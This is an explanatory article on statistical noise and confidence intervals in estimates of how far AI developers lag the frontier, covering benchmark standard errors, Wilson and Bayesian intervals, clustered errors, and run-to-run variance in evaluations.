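# Statistical noise and confidence intervals in estimates of how far AI developers lag the leader

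## What a lag in months claims, and where its errors come from

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Z.ai release new large AI models every few weeks or months. Testers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. Policymakers and investors learn little from a result such as 44% against 78%, so testers often convert the difference into time. A lag is the number of months between the date the leader reached a level of measured capability and the date a follower reached it. The leader's position at any date is the frontier, the best score that any released model has achieved by then.

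Most published lags compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through a service the developer controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models in early 2026. For skill at cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated a lag of four to seven months. The press repeats such numbers without a margin of error. In November 2026, for example, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave three to six months, perhaps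 growing to nine.

Whether a lag of four months can be distinguished from a lag of eight depends on how wide the confidence interval around each estimate is. A related question is how many of the leads that testers report between models reflect more than chance.

### From questions to months

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers every step in estimating a lag. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI ran it on nine capability benchmarks. One of them has 30 competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers between 0 and 999. The tester marks the model's answers, and the score is the share that are correct, which was 98.6% on that benchmark.

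Nine scores in different subjects do not settle which of two models is stronger overall. CAISI therefore combines them with item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that psychologists developed for human exams. Each AI model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each question $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability of a correct answer is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

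A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers that question correctly half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the full grid of results for 35 models on 15 benchmarks, some of them older ones it no longer reports separately. It then plots ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, comes from a similar fit to whole benchmark scores instead of single questions.

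CAISI then dates each model by its release and counts it as a frontier model if its ability exceeds that of every earlier model from the same country. Finally, a lag estimate needs a rule for choosing which past leader the follower has now matched. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so the lag is about six months.

### An invented case with five releases

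Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, release five models in one year, and a tester has already worked out a combined score for each.

| Release date | Model | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Alder 1 | 100 |
| 1 May | Alder 2 | 110 |
| 1 July | Birch 1 | 103 |
| 1 September | Alder 3 | 120 |
| 1 December | Birch 2 | 113 |

Alder sets the frontier all year. On 1 December Birch scores 113, and its lag depends on when Alder reached that score. No Alder model scored exactly 113, since Alder 2 scored below it and Alder 3 above it. Counting from the first Alder model to score at least 113 gives a lag of three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this formula to real models. Counting from the last Alder model below 113 gives seven months. A straight line between Alder 2 and Alder 3 passes 113 in early June, which gives 5.8 months. These three estimates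 use the same five scores and differ only in method, before any allowance for chance.

They are also all backward-looking lags, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. This is the usual meaning of "lag", and the one used below unless stated otherwise. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Birch gained 10 points in the five months between its two releases, or two a month, and needs seven more to reach Alder 3's 120. At that pace it would get there in mid-March, three and a half months after 1 December. Some writers, such as scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, count from the leader's release instead, which would make the same forecast six and a half months. Both figures assume that Birch keeps up its pace, which is poorly established because it comes from only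 two data points.

Once the follower has caught up, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags cover the same period and differ only in the date attached to them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which crossed several of the same score thresholds on 20 January 2025. The 4.3 months between them are a backward-looking lag as of January and a forward-looking lag as of September, though nobody could have measured the lag in September.

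### Standard error and confidence interval

The 113 in the table is an estimate. It might have come out at 110 or 117 if the tester had written other questions of the same kind or run the same ones on another day. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of this chance error. For a plain average over $n$ questions, it is the standard deviation of the question results divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

A 95% confidence interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. On PortBench, a test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, CAISI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 41.7 with a standard error of 4.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 33 to 51. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 43.8 is well inside that interval.

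The sign ± can mean either one standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval, which makes reports harder to compare. The GLM-5.2 assessment uses it for one standard error. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro two months earlier, CAISI gave the combined score as 800 ± 28, where 28 is the half-width of a 95% interval.

Suppose the standard error of Birch 2's score is three points. The frontier climbs 2.5 points a month, so moving the score two standard errors (six points) either way changes the estimated lag between Alder and Birch from 5.8 months to as little as 3.4 or as much as 8.2. This range allows for error in only one of the five scores.

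### Where the errors enter

In the order of the chain, the sources of error are these.

1. Question sampling error comes from which questions happened to be on the test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, separates accuracy on the fixed benchmark from accuracy over the wider pool of similar questions. The second kind has wider intervals, and NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second. A lag is a claim about capability, so it needs the second.

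2. Run-to-run variance is the change in a score when the same model takes the same test again under the same settings. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* traces it to the random sampling by which a model picks its words, to hardware that does not compute identically every time, to chance events in the test environment and to the evaluation procedure itself. Testers can average some of it away; AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks.

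3. The set-up is everything the tester chooses around the model: the prompt, the agent software that lets it use tools, the token budget (a limit on how much text it may process), the reasoning effort and the serving hardware. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

4. The choice of benchmarks can move a lag by months. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind on CAISI's overall measure and a little over four on its cyber measure, while yaroslavvb put it 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of other benchmarks. The lags that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists for 2026 range from four months on the ECI to about seven on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

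5. The fitted trend adds error because leaders release models only now and then, and many testers draw a line through the frontier to fill the spaces between. CAISI fits a straight line by least squares to frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards. Another starting model or a curve would give other dates, and a smooth line hides any real break in the pace. The frontier also has a bias of its own, the winner's curse: a model that sets a record has, on average, had some luck with the test. Developers with more models in the test get more chances at such luck.

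6. The rule for "caught up" decides between the three, 5.8 and seven months of the invented case. In Epoch AI's real one, a stricter rule turns four months into six.

7. Dates are less certain than they look. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to the company's Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, though possibly not to the same version. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI's table has a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a version release date of 16 April 2025. A follower that matched o3 would be almost four months further behind by one date than by the other.

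### What the published intervals cover

Only some of the ranges that accompany lag figures are confidence intervals. For example, the minimum and maximum in Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese with American models are the smallest and largest lags since 2023.

| Source and comparison | Lag | Range that accompanies it | What the range describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | ±28 points (95%) | chance error in the combined score |
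| Epoch AI, open against closed | 4 months | 7 to 11 ECI points (90%) | error in the average score gap |
| Epoch AI, China against the US | 7 months on average | 4 to 14 months | change in the lag over time |
| AISI, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months | the same 4 to 7 | results on two kinds of test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months (public tests), 8–10 (private) | 90% bands in months | error in a smoothed trend |

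Only the last row has a confidence interval in months. The intervals on scores usually cover both question sampling error and run-to-run variance, because the scatter between question results already includes the random variation in each answer. Epoch AI uses a bootstrap, which estimates error by redrawing the data with replacement many times and repeating the calculation. Some redraws omit a given benchmark score and others count it twice, so the interval also includes part of the error from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI draws a 95% band around its trend lines, which allows for error in the height and slope of a line but assumes the line is straight.

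Confidence intervals generally leave out uncertainty about the evaluation set-up, the rule for "caught up" and the dates. Epoch AI treats release dates as certain, which is reasonable for the day a model went on sale but much less so for the day its developer had the capability.

### Random and systematic error

Random error varies each time the tester repeats the work, so more data reduces it. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling the questions halves it. Question sampling error and run-to-run variance are both random errors.

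Systematic error shifts every repetition in the same direction. If a developer has trained its model on questions like those in public benchmarks, the model scores too high on all of them, and a bootstrap that resamples those scores reproduces the excess every time. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may understate the true gap. Another is that closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Other errors overstate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* warns that outside companies hosting open-weight models sometimes run them slightly wrong, which makes the models look worse than they are. AISI likewise thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it did not tune anything to bring out their best performance.

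The other sources of error can be systematic or random. A single prompt that suits one model better than another causes a systematic error in that comparison, but across many testers using many prompts, such errors would behave more like random ones. The same is true of benchmarks, unless they all share a flaw.

Suppose five of Birch 2's 113 points come from practice on public questions. The correct lag is then 7.8 months instead of 5.8. A tester who wrote ten times as many questions in the same public style would get a much narrower interval around the wrong number. Testing Birch on questions it hasn't trained on would expose the error, and *How far behind are open models?* attempts roughly this by comparing public with private benchmarks. Open models were about four months further behind on the private tests. The hosting problem may explain some of that difference, since testers who want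 to keep their questions secret often rely on outside hosts.

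## Putting an error bar on one score from a small test set

A model that solves 28 of 30 problems scores 93.3%. That score is exact for those 30 problems, but it is an estimate of the model's skill, meaning its average score over the wider pool of similar questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random draw from that pool, most of which nobody has written.

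Test questions are not really drawn at random from a larger pool. Writers choose them for a reason, often because current models fail at them, and no list of the whole pool exists. But without some assumption like random sampling, a score supports no claim beyond the test itself.

### The standard error of a proportion

Let $p$ be the model's true accuracy, meaning the chance that it correctly answers a question from the pool. Each question gives a result of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$, so the average result is $p$. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

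$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers out of $n$ has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $n$ to get a share divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root of this. The tester does not know $p$ and puts in the observed share $\hat p$ instead:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

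A score of 28 out of 30 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.933 \times 0.067 / 30} = 0.046$, or 4.6 percentage points. This error is largest for a model that gets half the questions right and shrinks as the score approaches 0% or 100%.

| Test | Questions | Worth of one question | SE at a score of 50% | SE at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 30 | 3.3 points | 9.1 | 5.5 |
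| FrontierMath Tier 4, private set (mathematics) | 41 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 55 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 285 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 489 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The third column shows the limit on how finely a test can measure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a set of 43 research-level problems. Two of them are public and Epoch AI's scores use the other 41, so one problem is worth 2.4 points. A model can score 95.1% (39 problems) or 97.6% (40 problems), but nothing in between. At a score near 50%, two standard errors are almost 16 points, or between six and seven problems.

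A mistake in a single answer key also matters on a set this small. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven others. Each faulty key had taken about two points from any model that gave the right answer, and the standard error doesn't include such mistakes.

### Scores near 100%

Two standard errors either side of 93.3% give an interval from 84% to 102%. The upper end is impossible, as it is for every score from 27 to 29 on a 30-question test. The problem is worse for a perfect score, because $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is then zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester knew the model's accuracy exactly. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at "100.0 ± 0.0" on OTIS AIME. But a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get all 30 problems right about one time in five, since $0.95^{30} = 0.21$.

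The statistician Edwin Wilson published a remedy in 1927. His method goes through the possible values of the true accuracy $p$ and keeps those for which the observed score would be unsurprising, meaning within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from $p$ and not from the observed score. The values to keep satisfy

$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

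This is a quadratic in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For a perfect score the lower end reduces to $n/(n+z^2)$, which for 30 questions is $30/33.84$, or about 89%.

| Result | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 | 50% to 84% | 49% to 81% |
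| 28 of 30 | 84% to 102% | 79% to 98% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 40 of 41 | 93% to 102% | 87% to 99.6% |

The two methods give nearly the same interval for scores in the middle of the scale. Near the top, the Wilson interval extends much further down than up, because a score of 93% leaves only 7 points above it.

### How often simple intervals miss

The simple interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined how many results a benchmark needs for this to hold, using simulated tests with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies evenly from between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the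 true accuracy, on these 80,000 tests.

With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests had even lower coverage. The bootstrap's coverage also fell short. Like the simple interval, the bootstrap interval has zero width for a perfect score, because resampling from 30 correct answers always gives 30 correct answers. When Bowyer and colleagues drew error bars for models' real results on the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, some had zero width and others extended past the ends of the scale.

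The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all accuracies, and leading models usually score near the top of a mathematics test, where the shortfall is larger. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the binomial formula puts the coverage of the simple interval at 88% on 100 questions and 78% on 30. Nearly all the misses on 30 questions occur when the model gets a perfect score. The Wilson interval covers the true accuracy about 94% of the time on 30 questions.

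Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $S$ correct answers out of $n$, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 28 of 30, that again gives 79% to 98%. They prefer both to Clopper and Pearson's 1934 "exact" interval, which contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time but is wider than necessary.

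A Bayesian interval depends on a starting assumption that may be arbitrary. In simulations where the assumption was wrong, for example because all the models were strong, the intervals came out too wide, but the excess faded as the number of questions grew. Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller recommends it for tests with a large number of questions. The disagreement is about small tests, where the Wilson interval did better in the simulations. The "few hundred" in the full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper is deliberately loose, because the size at which the simple formula becomes safe depends on the score and on how the questions relate to one another.

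### Questions that come in groups

All the formulas so far assume that questions are independent, but in many tests they aren't. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has several questions on each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, and a model that cannot solve a problem in French probably can't solve it in Thai either.

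Miller borrows the clustered standard error from the social sciences to deal with this. Write $s_{i,c}$ for the result on question $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar s$ for the overall score. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds up how far a group's results lie above or below the average. If results within a group are unrelated, the highs and lows mostly cancel, and the formula gives about the same standard error as the ordinary one. If they rise and fall together, the sums are large and the standard error is larger. With $K$ results in every group and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two results in the same group, it grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(K-1)\rho}$. This factor reaches $\sqrt K$ when $\rho = 1$, and each group then counts as one question.

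Miller compared the clustered error with the ordinary one for Anthropic's models. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. With a threefold error, DROP's roughly 9,600 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

Repeated attempts at the same question also form a group. A tester who runs a 30-problem test seven times has 210 answers but still only 30 problems. More attempts average out run-to-run variance, but they give no information about problems that are not on the test. Miller therefore warns against calculating one standard error across all the answers as if they were independent. *evalci* (2026), which presents a free software package for such calculations, cites Miller's threefold figure as an effect of repeated sampling. Miller measured it on questions that share a passage,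 so the figure for repeated attempts could be quite different, depending on how consistently a model gets the same problem right or wrong.

### Reconstructing CAISI's error bars

The score of 98.6 ± 0.8 that CAISI gives GLM-5.2 on OTIS AIME cannot come from one attempt at each of the 30 problems, because one mistake would give 96.7% and none would give 100%. At least seven attempts per problem are needed to produce 98.6%, with 207 correct answers out of 210. The simple formula with $n = 210$ then gives an error of 0.8, matching the table. A sample size of 210 also reproduces the other four entries in that row. Twelve attempts per problem could also give 98.6%, but with an error of 0.6.

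Results on the other two mathematics tests are consistent with four attempts per problem, or 220 answers for PUMaC and 232 for SMT. The one exception is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose SMT score of 95.0 ± 3.5 looks like 38 correct answers out of only 40.

ExploitBench has 41 recent security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model can capture up to 16 flags, ranging from reproducing a crash to executing arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags, with a printed error of 0.9 percentage points. Three runs of 41 flaws with 16 flags each would make 1,968 results, for which the simple formula gives an error of 0.92 points. Assuming three runs also reproduces the printed errors of the other three models in that row, while assuming two or four does not.

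CAISI does not state how many runs it made or which formula it used, so all this is inferred from arithmetic. The inference is fairly safe because the arithmetic matches so many entries. If it is right, CAISI calculated these errors as if repeated attempts, and flags from the same flaw, were independent.

How much the printed errors are too small depends on how the wrong answers are spread across problems. GLM-5.2 gave three wrong answers on OTIS AIME. If they were on three different problems, the clustered error is 0.8 percentage points, the same as the printed figure. If all three were on the same problem, it is 1.4 points, about 1.7 times as large. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, which is six wrong answers, and if they were all on one problem, its error rises from 1.2 to 2.8 points. With seven attempts per problem, the clustered error can be at most $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.6, times the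 printed one, which happens when a model gets each problem either right all seven times or wrong all seven times.

On ExploitBench the gap could be larger. Each flaw contributes 48 results, so the true error could in theory be up to $\sqrt{48}$, or almost seven, times the printed one. No model is likely to come near that limit, because the early flags are much easier than the late ones and a model seldom captures all or none. The printed error of 0.9 is right if the share of flags that GLM-5.2 captured varied from flaw to flaw with a standard deviation of about six points, which is one flag out of 16. With a standard deviation of 20 points, or about three flags, the error would be 3.1.

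There is a case for the smaller error bars if the tester only wants to know how a model does on these particular 30 problems. The problems are then fixed, and only the runs vary by chance. The pooled formula makes the error bar slightly too wide for this purpose, because it treats differences in difficulty between problems as luck. If the tester wants to measure general skill, the error bar is too narrow whenever the model tends to get the same problems right each time. NIST describes the ordinary standard error, with $n$ as the number of questions, as valid for the wider pool of questions and too wide for the fixed test.

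CAISI's staff published a better method in February 2026, five months before the GLM-5.2 assessment. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed models, which estimate the variation between questions separately from the variation between attempts at the same question. On data from 22 AI models, this gave narrower intervals for the wider pool of questions than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions about how difficulty varies. CAISI's combined ability score already gets part of this benefit because its IRT model gives each question its own difficulty, but the IRT model doesn't allow for an AI model being unusually good or bad at a particular question.

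Clustering the errors by problem is not enough for a test of 30 problems. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, and simple intervals with clustered errors still contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Without such a model, a tester can still bound the lower end of the interval. For GPT-5.5's perfect score, it lies between 89%, the Wilson limit if each problem counts once, and 98%, the limit if all 210 answers are independent.

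### Telling a standard error from a 95% interval

Error bars on charts are as ambiguous as the ± sign. A bar of one standard error either side looks the same as a 95% interval, but it covers the true value only about 68% of the time when the bell curve holds. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI draws one standard error for single benchmarks and 95% intervals for combined capability over time. In its later publication on Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, CAISI drew 95% intervals on the ExploitBench chart. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench result would therefore have a bar of 0.9 points either side in the first publication and 1.8 in the second.

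Readers can look in the caption to see what an error bar represents. Under the author checklist in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), a paper on language models for economic research, authors may use bars of one standard error if they say so. They should also state whether they mean the standard error or the standard deviation, which describes the scatter of single results and does not shrink as the test grows. They should avoid symmetric bars that extend past the possible range of scores.

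If an error bar isn't explained in the caption, its shape can help. A lopsided bar is an interval, probably a Wilson, Bayesian or bootstrap one, because a standard error extends equally both ways. For a symmetric bar, the reader can use the simple formula to calculate the standard error from the score and the number of questions. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points. The table lists ± 2.9, so the bar is one standard error from one attempt per challenge. A 95% interval would have been ± 5.7.

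If an error bar is shorter than the standard error formula gives for one attempt per problem, that is a sign that the tester pooled several attempts. On PUMaC, the formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points for a score of 95.5% on 55 problems, but the printed error is 1.4. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, which implies four attempts per problem. This check can mislead when a tester has pooled four attempts and drawn a 95% interval. Pooling halves the standard error, but a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the bar looks like one standard error from a single attempt.

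## Measuring how much a score changes when the same test is run again

The size of run-to-run variance determines how many runs a tester needs before a two-point gap between a leader and a follower means anything.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

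Even when a model always picks the most likely next token, its answers can change when the same test is run again. Computers round numbers off, so the order of a calculation can change the result. msuiche's *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ leaves 0, but doing the subtraction first leaves 0.1. The main cause of differences between runs is the load on the server, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from Thinking Machines Lab. Services process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A common explanation was that the many parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this explanation is incomplete, because a graphics processor can repeat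 the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get identical results to the last digit. Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but this happens many times in a long answer.

The lab sent one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions, which msuiche reports were identical for the first 102 tokens. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 completions matched, according to a forum summary also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version of this software and 61.5% for the lab's.

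A tester can use software that makes a model's output repeatable when running an open-weight model on its own machines, but not when testing a closed model. Repeatable output does not make a score more accurate, because the tester gets the same lucky or unlucky draw every time and cannot tell which it was by rerunning the test.

Small differences grow when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools, because each step depends on all the text before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) follows two runs of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a change to Django, a library for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program.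 The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Across all the runs compared in the paper, the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the text. Temperature 0 delayed the first difference but did not prevent it. For one model, its median position moved from token 5 to token 56.

### Servers and time limits

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for the same Claude model under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processor power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, and the loosest had no limit. From the strictest setting to the loosest, failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% of tasks to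 0.5%, and the score rose by six points.

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources reduced crashes sharply but didn't change the score significantly, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the score rose by almost four points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, since agents could now install large software packages or run tests that need a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

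A fixed resource limit is part of the set-up and shifts every run in the same direction. It also adds variance when conditions change between runs, for example when a model's service slows at busy times and the agent runs out of time. Anthropic noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day but did not measure the effect. It advises scepticism about gaps under three points unless the testers documented and matched their set-ups.

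Time limits can change scores substantially. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that changing the agent software around the same OpenAI model lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave every task the same eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

Benchmarks also change over time, because their tasks rely on outside software that its makers keep updating. Buchanan and colleagues found various defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After the defects were fixed, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, though the ranking hardly changed. Lag estimates often compare a follower's new model with a leader's model from months earlier. If only the follower's model was tested on the repaired version, part of the difference in scores is due to the repairs. Terminal-Bench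 now requires new runs after any change to the tasks or to the agent's environment.

### Sixty thousand attempts at software repair

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run variance on all 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a fault in real software and automated tests check the result. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training in programming) and Devstral-2, a larger model from Mistral. They tested each model with two agent programs, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at temperature zero and at the temperature its developer recommends. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the mean score in percent, plus or minus the standard deviation of the ten scores.

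| Model and agent software | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

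The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The paper's summary reports a standard deviation above 1.5 points at temperature 0, which is true of three of the six configurations. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same model differ by at least two points about a third of the time, and by at least three points about a sixth of the time.

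Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose in four of the table's six rows and stayed the same in two. The rises could be chance, because ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one agent program and 15 with the other, so the test was no longer measuring the same thing.

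Models solve many tasks on some attempts and fail them on others. With R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of long office tasks in a web browser, found that counting the best of three attempts raised scores by about eight points, even though the software was reset before every attempt. Comparing a leader's best of several attempts with a follower's single attempt will therefore overstate the lag.

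None of the three models was close to the frontier in 2026, so the figures may not carry over to leading models. If attempts at different tasks are independent, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed the simple standard error from the previous section. For a model that solves 90% of 500 tasks, this upper limit is 1.3 percentage points.

### Splitting the variance

When a tester runs $n$ questions $R$ times each, the variance of the average score is

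$$\text{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right).$$

The between-question part $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to the next. The within-question part $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much the result on the same question varies between runs, averaged over the questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data variance and prediction variance. For right-or-wrong questions the two parts add up to $p(1-p)$, so with one run the formula reduces to the simple one for a proportion. Adding runs reduces only the within-question contribution to the score's variance, whereas adding questions reduces both contributions.

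Suppose two models both average 80% on a 30-problem test. The first always solves the same 24 problems and fails the other six, so $\sigma_w^2 = 0$ and its standard error is 7.3 points however many times the tester runs the test. The second has an 80% chance of solving each problem, so $\sigma_b^2 = 0$ and averaging seven runs cuts its standard error from 7.3 to 2.8 points. The tester can't distinguish the two models from a single run.

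Real models lie between these extremes. Miller gives an example where the chances of success on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The average is then one half and the total variance is $1/4$. Of this, $1/12$ is between questions, which is the variance of an even spread from 0 to 1, and the remaining $1/6$ is within questions. The table applies this to a test of 100 questions and compares repeated runs with using the same number of answers on new questions.

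| Total answers | SE with 100 questions, repeated | SE with every answer on a new question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 600 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| no limit | 2.9 | 0 |

Adding new questions is always at least as good as rerunning the old ones if both cost the same. New questions usually cost more, because someone has to write and check them, while another run takes only computing time.

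On SWE-Bench, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym scored 34.4%, for which the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points on one run, or a variance of 4.5 squared points. Variation between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, accounts for about 2.25 of that variance, or half. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, and no number of runs would reduce it below 1.5. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, variation between runs makes up only about a quarter of the variance, and unlimited runs would reduce the standard error from 2.2 to 1.9 points.

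Repeating the test seems to reduce noise even less on shorter tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) has results for 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Pooling all the answers gives an interval typically 2.05 times too narrow for the wider pool of problems, close to the maximum of $\sqrt 5$, or 2.24, for five runs. This implies that about four-fifths of the variance is between problems. The same interval is typically 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set of 99 problems.

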